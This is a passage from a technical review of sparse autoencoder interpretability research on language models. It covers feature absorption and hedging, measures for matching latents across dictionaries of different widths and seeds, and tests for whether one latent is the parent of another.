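The "short" example shows that the missing information was still in the dictionary. The main layer 3 latent for "s" has an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.81. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction for "s", about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. When the team switched it off, the model's score for the correct letter, relative to its average score for the others, fell by more than 6. Switching off any other latent changed this difference by less than 0.5. When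 they first removed the probe direction from the "short" latent, switching it off no longer had this effect, which is strong evidence that this latent carried the letter information.

They automated the test as follows:

1. They found the main latents for each letter, adding a latent to the set only if it raised F1 by more than 0.03. This kept ordinary splits, such as "l" and "L", from counting as gaps.
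2. They collected tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which no main latent fired.
3. For each of these tokens, they estimated how much each latent contributed to the model's correct answer.
4. They counted a token as absorbed if the most important latent had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classified correctly. For example, if the probe classifies 1,000 tokens correctly, the main latents miss 150 of them, and 80 of those 150 pass the last step, the rate is 80/1,000, or 8%.

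This measure probably undercounts absorption, because it doesn't count parents that fire weakly or cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. But Shi and colleagues note that it also depends on hand-set thresholds and has no estimate of false positives. It stops working at about layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, where attention has already moved the letter information to the end of the prompt. Switching off latents at the original token then has little effect, whether or not absorption occurs.

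### How the rate changes with width and sparsity

Chanin and colleagues found higher absorption rates in wider and sparser dictionaries, with averages of up to about 35%, but no clear pattern across layers. They also found absorption in the dictionaries they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing dictionaries, supports the finding about width. According to Shi and colleagues, going from 4K to 65K latents increased absorption in every architecture tested except one with a built-in hierarchy.

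In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) repeated the first-letter test on 36 of the benchmark's dictionaries, all at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. TopK dictionaries with 65K latents had average absorption rates of 22–32% when 20 to 40 latents were active per token. When 160 or more were active, no TopK dictionary of any width exceeded 2.4%.

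They also used a simpler measure that needs no probe. It is the share of a letter's tokens on which a more specific latent fires but no main latent does. The table gives this share for four TopK dictionaries, along with two properties of the main latent.

| Width | Active latents per token | Tokens where only a specific latent fires | How often the main latent fires when a specific one does | Main latent's precision |
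|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 40 | 2% | 65% | 0.58 |
| 65K | 40 | 35% | 41% | 0.80 |
| 65K | 160 | 4% | 91% | 0.42 |
| 65K | 640 | 0% | 99% | 0.16 |

The first two rows show the effect of width at equal sparsity, and the last three show the effect of sparsity at equal width. Allowing more active latents closes the gaps but makes the parent less specific. With 640 active latents, the main latent for one letter fires on at least half the tokens for each of about nine letters, on average. "Starts with S" would therefore be a poor label for such a latent, even though it rarely fails to fire on tokens that start with S.

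A low absorption rate can also mean there is no parent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found rates of at most 7.8% in ReLU dictionaries. But in the sparsest of these, the main latents fired on as little as 9% of a letter's tokens, and no other latent took over the tokens they missed. Interpreting the rate therefore also requires the parent's recall.

The TopK results also fit the $\delta$ construction fairly well. In the sparsest TopK dictionaries, the parent latent's value before the activation rule was still positive on 85–96% of the tokens where only a specific latent fired. The parent was still responding to the letter, but too weakly for TopK to keep it. When $\delta$ is slightly below 1, the parent also has a small positive value that TopK would discard.

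### Whether the absorbing latent is a child

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested whether absorbing latents cover part of their parent's scope, as "short" covers part of "starts with S". They counted a latent as lying inside its parent if the parent fired on at least 70% of the latent's tokens, and none of the 7,067 absorbing latents they tested qualified. This is weaker evidence against containment than it looks, because absorption removes the joint firing that the test requires. A latent for "short" that fully absorbed "starts with S" would also fail, although every one of its tokens begins with "s".

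About half the tokens on which the absorbing latents fired did not begin with the letter in question, which is a better reason for doubt. In one dictionary, the main latent for "s" missed 682 test tokens. Other latents absorbed 486 of these, and one of them absorbed 306. That latent fires on "st" anywhere in a token, including "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens it fires on begin with "s". It overlaps with the "s" latent but is not a narrower version of it, so the label "starts with S, specifically ST" would be wrong.

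A gap is a reason to look for an absorbing latent, but some gaps aren't caused by another latent. The main latents for "b" and "m" missed many Indonesian verbs with the prefixes *ber-* and *meN-*. Among the missed verbs that the probe classified correctly, other latents had absorbed only 1 of 84 for "b" and 6 of 243 for "m". The model seems to encode the first letter of these words weakly, so other latents had little to absorb. Overall, absorption accounted for only 19% of the tokens missed by the latents chosen to represent the letters, though its share was much larger in wide, sparse TopK dictionaries.

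### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption gets worse with width, but taking parents from a narrow dictionary carries a different risk, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. If a dictionary has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately, a latent for one of them tends to include some of the other.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose the dictionary has a single latent, which uses the same direction for encoding and decoding. The parent feature occurs alone with probability $p_{10}$ and together with the child with probability $p_{11}$. If the latent's direction is $\cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$, the expected squared error is

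$$p_{10}\sin^2\theta + p_{11}(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

At $\theta = 0$ the latent represents only the parent. The slope of the error there is $-2p_{11}$, so turning the latent slightly toward the child reduces the error if the two features ever occur together. With $p_{10} = 0.3$ and $p_{11} = 0.1$, the error is 0.100 for the pure parent and falls to a minimum of about 0.070 at $\theta \approx 17$ degrees. The best latent then has a cosine of 0.96 with the parent feature and 0.29 with the child feature. In the paper's loss curves for this case, adding a sparsity penalty did not move the minimum.

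Hedging can also occur between features that have no hierarchy. When two features were positively correlated but each could occur alone, the latent mixed them under a weak sparsity penalty but not under a strong one. When they were negatively correlated, the latent for one feature included a negative amount of the other, and a stronger penalty did not prevent this. When the dictionary had enough latents for both, it recovered the correlated features correctly.

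| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty or limit | Reconstruction error |
| Features involved | Parent and child | Any correlated features |
| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few |
| Effect on the general latent | Its encoder excludes the child; its decoder stays clean | Its encoder and decoder both mix in the other feature |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |

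To look for hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries at layer 12, added 64 new latents to each, and continued training. They also continued training a copy of each without the new latents. If an old latent had been hedging, its decoder direction should lose a component along the new latents' directions. They measured this change and subtracted the change expected for random directions. Hedging was much stronger at widths of 4,096 and below, but still present at 65,536, the largest width they tested.

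In one case, they added a single latent to a dictionary with 8,192. The new latent fired where a web page's HTML code included CSS files, which set the page's style. The existing latent that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link such files. The "rel" latent had apparently contained part of the CSS feature, although the texts it fired on gave little sign of this.

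Probably no available dictionary is wide enough to rule out hedging. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with artificial features, recommends training dictionaries with fewer latents than there are features, because it says this is always the case with language models. Too few active latents can have a similar effect. In a small artificial example in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), latents mix correlated features when the dictionary allows 1.8 active latents on average and the data need 2.0. Gemma Scope 2 uses a nested training method called Matryoshka, which reduces absorption according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026). However, the narrow inner levels of a Matryoshka dictionary are more prone to hedging.

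Whether a mixed latent is a mistake depends on what the dictionary is supposed to recover. Shi and colleagues point out that the language model may merge correlated features itself, in which case a mixed latent could describe the model correctly. Retraining with more latents shows that a latent's direction depends on the dictionary's width, but it cannot show which direction is closer to the model's own representation.

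### What this means for labels

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso illustrate absorption with a latent for cities in the USA that does not fire on New York or Detroit. An explainer given only the texts on which this latent fires would find Chicago, Boston and Houston, and reasonably label it "cities in the USA". That label describes the concept well but wrongly implies that the latent fires on New York and Detroit.

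As with the court-citation latent, detection scoring would rarely expose the error. If one in 500 random excerpts mentions New York, a test with the usual 100 firing and 100 random excerpts has about an 18% chance of including one. Even then, the mistake would lower accuracy by only half a percentage point.

Matching the New York latent to the latent for US cities reveals the exception. One can then collect the texts on which the child fires and the parent does not, and check whether the parent's label covers them. But a matching method that relies only on joint firing could miss the pair, because the parent does not fire on these texts.

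The child's label can be incomplete too. The label "New York" describes when the latent fires, but under absorption the latent's decoder direction also adds the information that this is a US city. Switching off the US cities latent would therefore not remove that information from the reconstruction for New York, just as switching off the "s" latent would do nothing on "short".

Exceptions also differ between dictionaries, as the latent for words beginning with "a" showed, so a label copied from one width to another because the directions match could be accurate in the first dictionary and wrong in the second. Some latents also have too many exceptions to list in a label. In a 65K TopK dictionary with 40 active latents per token, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found about 79 absorbing latents per letter, and it took 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens.

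With hedging, the labels misstate how two latents are related. Suppose a narrow dictionary's latent for French text also contains some of the direction for cheese, because the two often occur together. A cheese latent in a wider dictionary would then resemble the French latent, and a label such as "French text, specifically about cheese" would wrongly treat cheese as a subtype of French text. Checking whether the cheese latent also fires on English cheese recipes would expose the mistake.

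## Measuring whether two latents correspond

Whether two latents count as matched depends on how their similarity is measured and on the rule that turns scores into matches. Papers use "similarity" both for comparing latents' weights and for comparing the tokens on which they fire, but the two comparisons can give different results. For example, when a French latent contains part of the direction for cheese, comparing weights links it to a wider dictionary's cheese latent, while comparing tokens may not.

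### The measures

Latent $i$ comes from one dictionary and latent $j$ from another, and both dictionaries are run on the same $N$ tokens. Latent $i$ has decoder direction $d_i$, encoder direction $e_i$ and activation $f_i$. It is active on $n_i$ tokens, and $j$ is also active on $n_{ij}$ of those. In the last two rows of the table, $i$ is the possible parent and $j$ the possible child.

| Measure | Formula | Symmetric |
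|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | $\dfrac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}$ | yes |
| Encoder cosine | $\dfrac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_j\rVert}$ | yes |
| Pearson correlation | $\dfrac{\operatorname{cov}(f_i, f_j)}{\operatorname{sd}(f_i)\,\operatorname{sd}(f_j)}$ | yes |
| Jaccard overlap | $\dfrac{n_{ij}}{n_i + n_j - n_{ij}}$ | yes |
| Coverage | $\dfrac{n_{ij}}{n_j}$ | no |
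| Converse of coverage | $\dfrac{n_{ij}}{n_i}$ | no |

Decoder cosine and encoder cosine can both be computed from the dictionaries' weights alone. Decoder cosine compares what the latents add to the reconstruction, and encoder cosine compares what they respond to. Both leave out biases, thresholds and the competition between latents under TopK, so two latents with the same encoder direction can still fire at very different rates. Leask and colleagues chose decoder cosine over comparing activations because it takes less compute and reflects a latent's effect on the reconstruction.

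The other measures have to be computed on a sample of text. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, computed all four for dictionaries on GPT-2 small, using 10 million tokens. They call coverage "necessity" and its converse "sufficiency". Because the latents' maximum activations varied widely, they counted a latent as active only when it reached 20% of its own maximum. The choice of cutoff can determine whether an absorbed parent counts as active. In the artificial run described earlier, the parent's activation falls from 1.00 to 0.22 when its child is also active, so it would count as active there with a 20% cutoff but not with a 25% cutoff.

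### What symmetric measures leave out

Suppose that in a million tokens a parent fires on 1,000, its child on 300, and both on 285. Coverage is 285/300, or 0.95, and the converse is 285/1,000, or 0.285. Jaccard overlap is 285/1,015, or 0.28. If each latent counts as 1 when active and 0 otherwise, the Pearson correlation is

$$\frac{N n_{ij} - n_i n_j}{\sqrt{n_i (N - n_i)\, n_j (N - n_j)}} \approx 0.52$$

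Swapping the two latents exchanges 0.95 and 0.285 but leaves 0.28 and 0.52 unchanged, so neither symmetric score indicates which latent is broader. Two latents that each fire on 1,000 tokens and share 520 of them also have a correlation of 0.52, although neither set of tokens contains the other.

Symmetric scores also penalize a child for being small. Even if all 300 of the child's tokens were among the parent's, Jaccard overlap would be only 0.30 and the correlation 0.55. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for a latent that splits cleanly into children that fire at the parent's strength on separate parts of its tokens. The paper measures activation similarity with Pearson's formula without subtracting the means, which makes little difference for rarely active latents. A child with a share $s$ of the parent's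 energy (its average squared activation) then has a similarity of $\sqrt{s}$ with the parent. If the parent splits evenly into ten, each child scores 0.32. A cutoff of 0.7 would reject every child with less than 49% of the parent's energy, even after a clean split.

With latents this sparse, a score can depend on a handful of tokens. For one pair of adjacent layers, Balcells and colleagues found that at least 96% of latent pairs fired together ten times or fewer in 2 million tokens, and 86% did so in 10 million. They warn that correlations based on fewer than about ten joint firings may be spurious. Increasing the sample to 100 million tokens changed their correlations by only 0.00019 on average, but this is weak evidence that the correlations are stable for rare latents, because most of the pairs in the average have correlations near zero. Coverage is also uncertain when counts are small.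 A child that fires on ten tokens and shares nine with a possible parent has a coverage of 0.90, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.55 to nearly 1, even if the tokens are independent.

### Where direction and firing disagree

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder cosine and activation similarity do not constrain each other, even if both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly. Two latents can add the same direction on different tokens, which gives a decoder cosine of 1 and an activation similarity of 0. Two latents for properties that always occur together can fire on the same tokens but add orthogonal directions.

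Absorption moves the two measures in opposite directions. In the earlier construction, the parent's decoder direction is $f_1$ and the child's is $f_2 + \delta f_1$, where $\delta$ is the amount of the parent feature that the child has taken over. The dot product of the two directions is $\delta$ and the child's has length $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, so the decoder cosine is

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}$$

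The encoder cosine is the same number with a minus sign, because the parent's encoder subtracts the direction that the child's encoder detects. The table gives these values and the others for a parent feature active on 25% of inputs and a child feature active on 5%. All of them are derived from the construction, not measured on a trained dictionary.

| $\delta$ | Decoder cosine | Encoder cosine | Coverage, any activation | Coverage, 20% cutoff | Pearson correlation |
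|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 1 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 1 | 0 | −0.06 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | −0.11 |

Without absorption, coverage is perfect and the decoder cosine is zero, so a search by direction misses the parent. With full absorption, the decoder cosine is 0.71 and coverage is zero, so a search by joint firing misses it. A decoder cosine cutoff of 0.7 would find the parent only once $\delta$ reached 0.98. The opposite signs of the two cosines could help flag absorption, if trained dictionaries show the same pattern.

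These figures assume that the features are orthogonal and equally strong. Related latents in real dictionaries often have similar directions, so a child may well have a clearly positive decoder cosine with its parent even without absorption. If the child feature is five times as strong as the parent feature, the decoder cosine under full absorption is only $1/\sqrt{26}$, or about 0.20. The "short" latent in Gemma 2 2B seems to be such a case, since it activates strongly but has a low cosine. Both measures could therefore miss the same absorbed parent.

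In practice the two measures often agree. Leask and colleagues compared them for the GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents and found an $R^2$ of 0.87 among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found similar agreement between dictionaries for Pythia-70M that differed only in random seed. For latents with a decoder cosine match above 0.7 in every other seed, the median correlation between a latent's activations and those of its best match by decoder cosine was 0.90. For the second-best match it was at most 0.03.

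These two results are good evidence that a high decoder cosine identifies a latent that has persisted. They are weaker evidence about parents and children, because many children probably have cosines below 0.5 with their parents, a range neither result covers.

Two latents can also match without being interchangeable. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on dictionaries for two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li switched off a latent, separately switched off its match in a dictionary trained with another seed, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the first change's squared size. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width. No pairs passed when the second dictionary had random decoder directions.

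At the dictionary's own layer, the corresponding error has a simple formula:

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the activation similarity computed without subtracting means, and $r$ is the overall strength of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. With equal strengths, the error is at most 0.25 only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.875. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 cannot pass, because even perfectly proportional activations with the best possible $r$ leave an error of 0.51. Li found that this formula mispredicted the full output test for at most 1.3% of pairs in any setting, compared with 3.4% for a rule based on the decoder and encoder cosines. A cutoff of 0.7 may be reasonable for finding related latents, but it is too loose for copying a label or an intervention from one latent to the other without further checks.

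### From scores to matches

A table of scores does not yet say which latents match. Suppose a narrow dictionary has a legal latent and a French latent at right angles, and the latents of a wider dictionary have these decoder cosines with them:

| Latent in the wider dictionary | Legal | French |
|---|---|---|
| Court citations | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Contract clauses | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| French statutes | 0.71 | 0.70 |
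| Crossword clues | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With a cutoff of 0.7, the common rules give different answers.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor, starting from the wider dictionary | Citations, contracts and statutes all match legal |
| Nearest neighbor, starting from the narrower dictionary | Legal matches citations; French matches statutes |
| Mutual nearest neighbor | Legal matches citations |
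| One-to-one assignment | Legal matches citations; French matches statutes |
| Thresholded groups | One group with every latent except crossword clues |
| Sparse combination | Statutes are a mixture of legal and French; citations and contracts are mostly legal |

The nearest-neighbor rule matches each latent to its highest-scoring counterpart. When matching starts from the wider dictionary, several children can share a parent, but each child gets only one parent. The latent for French statutes is therefore not matched to its French parent, which scores 0.01 below the top match. When matching starts from the narrower dictionary, each parent gets only one child.

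Two latents are mutual nearest neighbors if each is the other's best match. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, prefer this rule because it is the most conservative of the three they compare. It suits a search for latents that have persisted, but it is a poor choice for splits because it keeps at most one child per parent.

One-to-one assignment uses each latent at most once and maximizes the total score, usually with a procedure called the Hungarian algorithm. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, turn the result into a single score for two dictionaries $A$ and $B$, the mean correlation coefficient. Despite its name, it averages decoder cosines:

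$$\text{MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{M} \sum_{(i,j)\in M} \frac{|d_i \cdot d_j|}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}$$

$M$ ranges over all one-to-one matchings, and $n$ is the width of the narrower dictionary. Because of the absolute value, two latents with opposite directions count as a perfect match, even though they add opposite vectors to the reconstruction. The one-to-one rule causes a bigger problem when the widths differ. In the step from 768 to 1,536 latents described earlier, 879 of the wider dictionary's latents had a counterpart with similarity above 0.7. The rule can match at most 768 of them, so at least 111 would wrongly appear to have no counterpart.

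Comparisons at equal width do not reveal this problem. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) replaced nearest neighbors with one-to-one assignment between seeds, and the two sets of matched latents were almost identical, with an intersection over union of 0.978.

Thresholded groups are the connected groups that Leask and colleagues used for their swaps. They preserve both parents of the French statutes latent, but they can also join latents that have nothing in common, such as the legal and French latents. Longer chains can join latents that are even further apart.

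The remaining rule in the table approximates a decoder direction as a weighted sum of a few directions from the other dictionary. It resembles the meta-SAE, except that the components come from an existing dictionary. Li (2026) tried this between seeds on Pythia-70M in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*. For each seed, Li built a graph of how strongly latents at one layer affect latents at the next, then tried to rebuild one seed's graph from another's. Sparse combinations recovered 57% of the graph's squared size, compared with 22% for one-to-one matching. Combinations have more freedom to fit, but they also beat random combinations with the same number of terms. Only 20% of decoder directions had a good enough fit from a single latent in the other seed.

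However, a combination of latents is harder to label. A two-term label like "French and legal" is readable, but one for a mixture of six latents with different weights probably isn't.

Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport, which divides each latent's energy among counterparts in the other dictionary instead of picking one. Energies are normalized to sum to 1 in each dictionary. The transport plan moves all the energy from one dictionary's latents to the other's, minimizing the total amount moved, weighted by how much the two latents' activations differ. In practice, they add a term that spreads the plan slightly. If $a_i$ is latent $i$'s share of its dictionary's energy and $P_{ij}$ is the amount that moves from $i$ to $j$, then $P_{ij}/a_i$ is the fraction of latent $i$ that corresponds to $j$.

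These fractions depend on the direction of the comparison, as coverage does. In two dictionaries for a tiny story-writing model, Suvorikova and colleagues found a pair of latents whose top tokens included "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of the first latent's energy went to the second, but that energy made up only 54.76% of the second latent's energy.

Transport can also represent absorption. Suppose a general latent has 80% of the energy in one dictionary and a specific latent has 20%. In the other dictionary, one latent has absorbed the specific case and a quarter of the general latent's energy. The plan moves 60% of the total energy from the general latent to its direct counterpart and 20% from the general latent to the absorbing latent. The absorbing latent also receives the specific latent's 20%, so half of its energy comes from each. Suvorikova and colleagues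 prove this for four latents in isolation, assuming the two original latents fire in proportion wherever they overlap. In a full dictionary, all latents compete for the same energy, and the fractions also depend on the choice of text and on how much the plan spreads. The approach looks promising for splits and composites, but the experiments used dictionaries of equal width.

### How much changes with the seed alone

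When a latent has no match in a dictionary of another width, the change in width may not be the reason, because retraining at the same width can also lose matches. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how often retraining does this. They trained two TopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents on an MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random seed. They matched the latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same counterpart and both cosines were at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents met this standard, and 30% did for a dictionary with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still appeared in no other seed.

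Many of the unmatched latents had good labels. One was labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", and the label had a detection score of 0.865, but the latent's assigned counterpart had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something else. A high label score is therefore poor evidence that another dictionary will have the same latent.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2 to estimate the chance that each latent reappears in another dictionary. A latent's reappearance rate is the share of the other dictionaries that contain a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to its own. The average rate was about 75%, but most latents had rates near 0% or 100%. They called a latent stable if its rate was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. The table gives some of their results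 for different kinds of dictionary at the same width.

| Dictionary | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The noise floor therefore depends heavily on the training method. The 94% match rate that Leask and colleagues found between GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size should not serve as a baseline for TopK or JumpReLU dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose also found that the overlap between seeds fell as dictionaries got wider, so a baseline from the narrow dictionary alone would understate the noise in a comparison with a wide one.

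Allowing more active latents also reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. In Lim and colleagues' dictionaries of 8,192 latents, after a billion tokens, 64% of latents had a match in both other seeds when 64 were active per token, 56% when 128 were active, and 3.4% when 256 were active. Most latents in the last dictionary rarely or never fired, but only about 16% of the rest had matches in both other seeds. Longer training helped only up to a point in Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries, where the unstable share leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

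Song and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that suitable training choices can make dictionaries consistent. They obtained a mean correlation coefficient of about 0.80 for TopK dictionaries on language model activations. This score is compatible with the lower figures because it is an average, while those figures are shares above a cutoff. If 70% of latents had a match with a cosine of 0.95 and the rest had one of 0.45, the average would be 0.80 even though 30% of latents had no good match. Song and colleagues also found TopK much better than ReLU at recovering known features from artificial data, scoring 0.97 against 0.63. But ReLU did better in the dictionaries trained on real language models, which seems more relevant to matching.

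At the low end, Borobia and colleagues found that only 1.1% to 3.9% of latents were mutual nearest neighbors with similarity above 0.7 between seeds. This is probably due more to the small training set, only 1.5 million tokens, than to the strict matching rule, since different rules give similar results at equal width.

A shared random seed can make dictionaries look more alike than they otherwise would. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Some of the agreement between Gemma Scope dictionaries may therefore come from their common starting point, particularly when they have the same shape, as they do across the layers of one model. The extra seeds in Gemma Scope 2 provide a fairer baseline.

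Chance resemblance is a much smaller concern. When Lim and colleagues rotated one dictionary at random, which preserves the angles within it but destroys its relation to the other, no pair of latents reached a cosine of 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that the share of stable latents was much smaller. Some labels for those latents still had high detection scores.

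An unstable latent can still reflect something real in the model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of one seed lie mostly in a lower-dimensional part of the activation space, and that the same part accounts well for the unstable latents of other seeds. They reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane. Dictionaries recovered the other 80 features almost every time, but the latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, apparently because the plane was divided differently for each seed. In such cases, comparing groups or sparse combinations of latents makes more sense than looking for a single counterpart.

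The reappearance rate also indicates how strongly a missing match suggests that a feature is absent. Suppose a latent in a wide dictionary has no match in a narrow one, and assume that a narrow dictionary that captured the same feature would produce a match as often as a retrained copy of the wide dictionary does. If the latent reappears in 98% of copies, a missing match is 50 times as likely when the narrow dictionary lacks the feature as when it has it. If the latent reappears in 20% of copies, the ratio is 1.25, so a missing match is almost no evidence that the feature is absent.

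Estimating these rates directly requires training several dictionaries, which takes a lot of compute at large widths. Lim and colleagues instead use six statistics from a single dictionary to predict which latents will reappear. The best single predictor was how close a latent's decoder direction is to its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary, with latents in crowded regions more likely to reappear. Together, the six statistics ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency alone. A predictor fitted on Pythia-70M still ranked 77% of such pairs correctly on GPT-2 small after they rescaled the statistics, but it did worse than chance without rescaling. They tested it only on TopK dictionaries, so it would need checking against a few retrained copies before being used on Gemma Scope's JumpReLU dictionaries.

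## What makes one latent the parent of another

Two latents can match closely without either being a narrower version of the other. A label such as "legal terms, specifically court citations" is right only if the legal latent is the parent of the citation latent. Most papers test this with coverage, the share of the child's active tokens on which the parent also fires, and accept a pair when coverage exceeds a threshold. The reasoning is that every court citation is legal text, so anything that activates the citation latent should also activate the legal one.

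An absorbed parent is a real parent but fails this test. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that unrelated latents can pass it.

### Unrelated latents with high coverage

Cao and colleagues trained dictionaries with 24,576 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 small. One latent fires on 20% of test tokens, but they could find no meaning in those tokens. Its decoder direction is close to the direction in which the model's activations vary most. Most of the rarely active latents they could interpret had perfect coverage with it, so by the usual definition it is the parent of a large part of the dictionary.

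A high firing rate cannot fully explain this. If two latents fired independently, one active on 20% of all tokens would be active on only about 20% of the tokens where the other fires. The dictionary's design may be part of the reason. It is a Tree SAE, the architecture the paper introduces, in which a latent can fire only when its assigned parent does.

The other example is a latent that fires mainly on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". Three latents count as its children by coverage. Two of them fire on narrower expressions of time, including Monday, but the third fires on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". It counts as a child because the time latent fires weakly on these political words, and coverage counts any activation above zero.

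A higher cutoff, such as the 20% of a latent's maximum activation that Balcells and colleagues used, would probably help remove accidental matches. But it can also remove partly absorbed parents, because they fire weakly too.

Coverage is still useful for listing candidates. In a standard TopK dictionary, one latent had five candidate children with coverage above 0.98, and all five were related to it. Across 100 randomly chosen parents, candidates with higher coverage also did better on the stricter test described below.

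Many papers use a relative of coverage called masked cosine similarity, which Bricken and colleagues introduced. For a possible parent $i$ and child $j$, it compares the two latents' activations only on tokens where the child fires:

$$\frac{\sum_{f_j>0} f_i f_j}{\sqrt{\sum_{f_j>0} f_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{f_j>0} f_j^2}}$$

The original version repeats this on the tokens where $i$ fires and keeps the larger value, which makes the measure symmetric. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) used only the tokens where the child fires. They used a threshold of 0.6 to link latents across separate dictionaries of 30 to 10,000 latents for a small story-writing model.

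Masked cosine does not solve the weak-activation problem, because it does not depend on overall strength. If the time latent fired at exactly a tenth of the political latent's strength on every political word, the score would be 1. Bussmann and colleagues multiplied the score by the ratio of the child's maximum activation to the parent's, hoping to reduce the influence of latents that barely activate. That ratio uses maxima over all text, so it would not show that a parent fires weakly on the child's tokens if the parent fires strongly elsewhere.

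Cao and colleagues tried four versions, with and without this scaling, and with real-valued or yes-or-no activations. The unscaled yes-or-no version found the most valid pairs. It is also the simplest, because with $n_j$ tokens for the child and $n_{ij}$ for both latents, the formula reduces to

$$\frac{n_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_{ij}\,n_j}} = \sqrt{\frac{n_{ij}}{n_j}}$$

This is the square root of coverage, so it ranks candidate parents in exactly the same order.

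### The reconstruction condition

To exclude unrelated pairs, Cao and colleagues add a condition on directions. Both the parent and the child must help to reconstruct the child's concept. They estimate the concept's direction as follows:

1. They collect the tokens on which the child fires.
2. They train a linear probe to distinguish the model's activations on those tokens from its activations on all others.
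3. They take the probe's weights, scaled to length 1, as the concept direction $v_j$.

The reconstruction score is then

$$\min(v_j \cdot d_j,\; v_j \cdot d_i)$$

where all directions have length 1. If the child's cosine with the probe is 0.6 and the parent's is 0.3, the score is 0.3. An unrelated parent with a cosine of 0.02 would bring it down to 0.02, however well the child fits. In their larger experiments, the team used ranks instead, requiring both latents to be among the five in the dictionary with the highest cosine to the probe.

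The condition handles both counterexamples correctly. The time latent scores high with its two time-related children and much lower with the political one. The dense latent's cosine with the probes of ten latents it covered was so low that it ranked only within the top 20,000 or so of the 24,576 latents.

Direction alone is not enough either. For the Monday latent's probe, the time latent had the third-highest cosine, behind a latent for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly". The prefix latent would be the better parent of Monday if reconstruction were the only condition. Cao and colleagues therefore require both conditions, using coverage to check that the parent is broad enough and reconstruction to check that its meaning is related.

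The main drawback is computing time, since every candidate child needs its own probe, while coverage needs only counts. Using the child's encoder direction instead would avoid the probes, but the team argues that training makes this direction nearly perpendicular to the parent's decoder direction, so it couldn't distinguish right parents from wrong ones.

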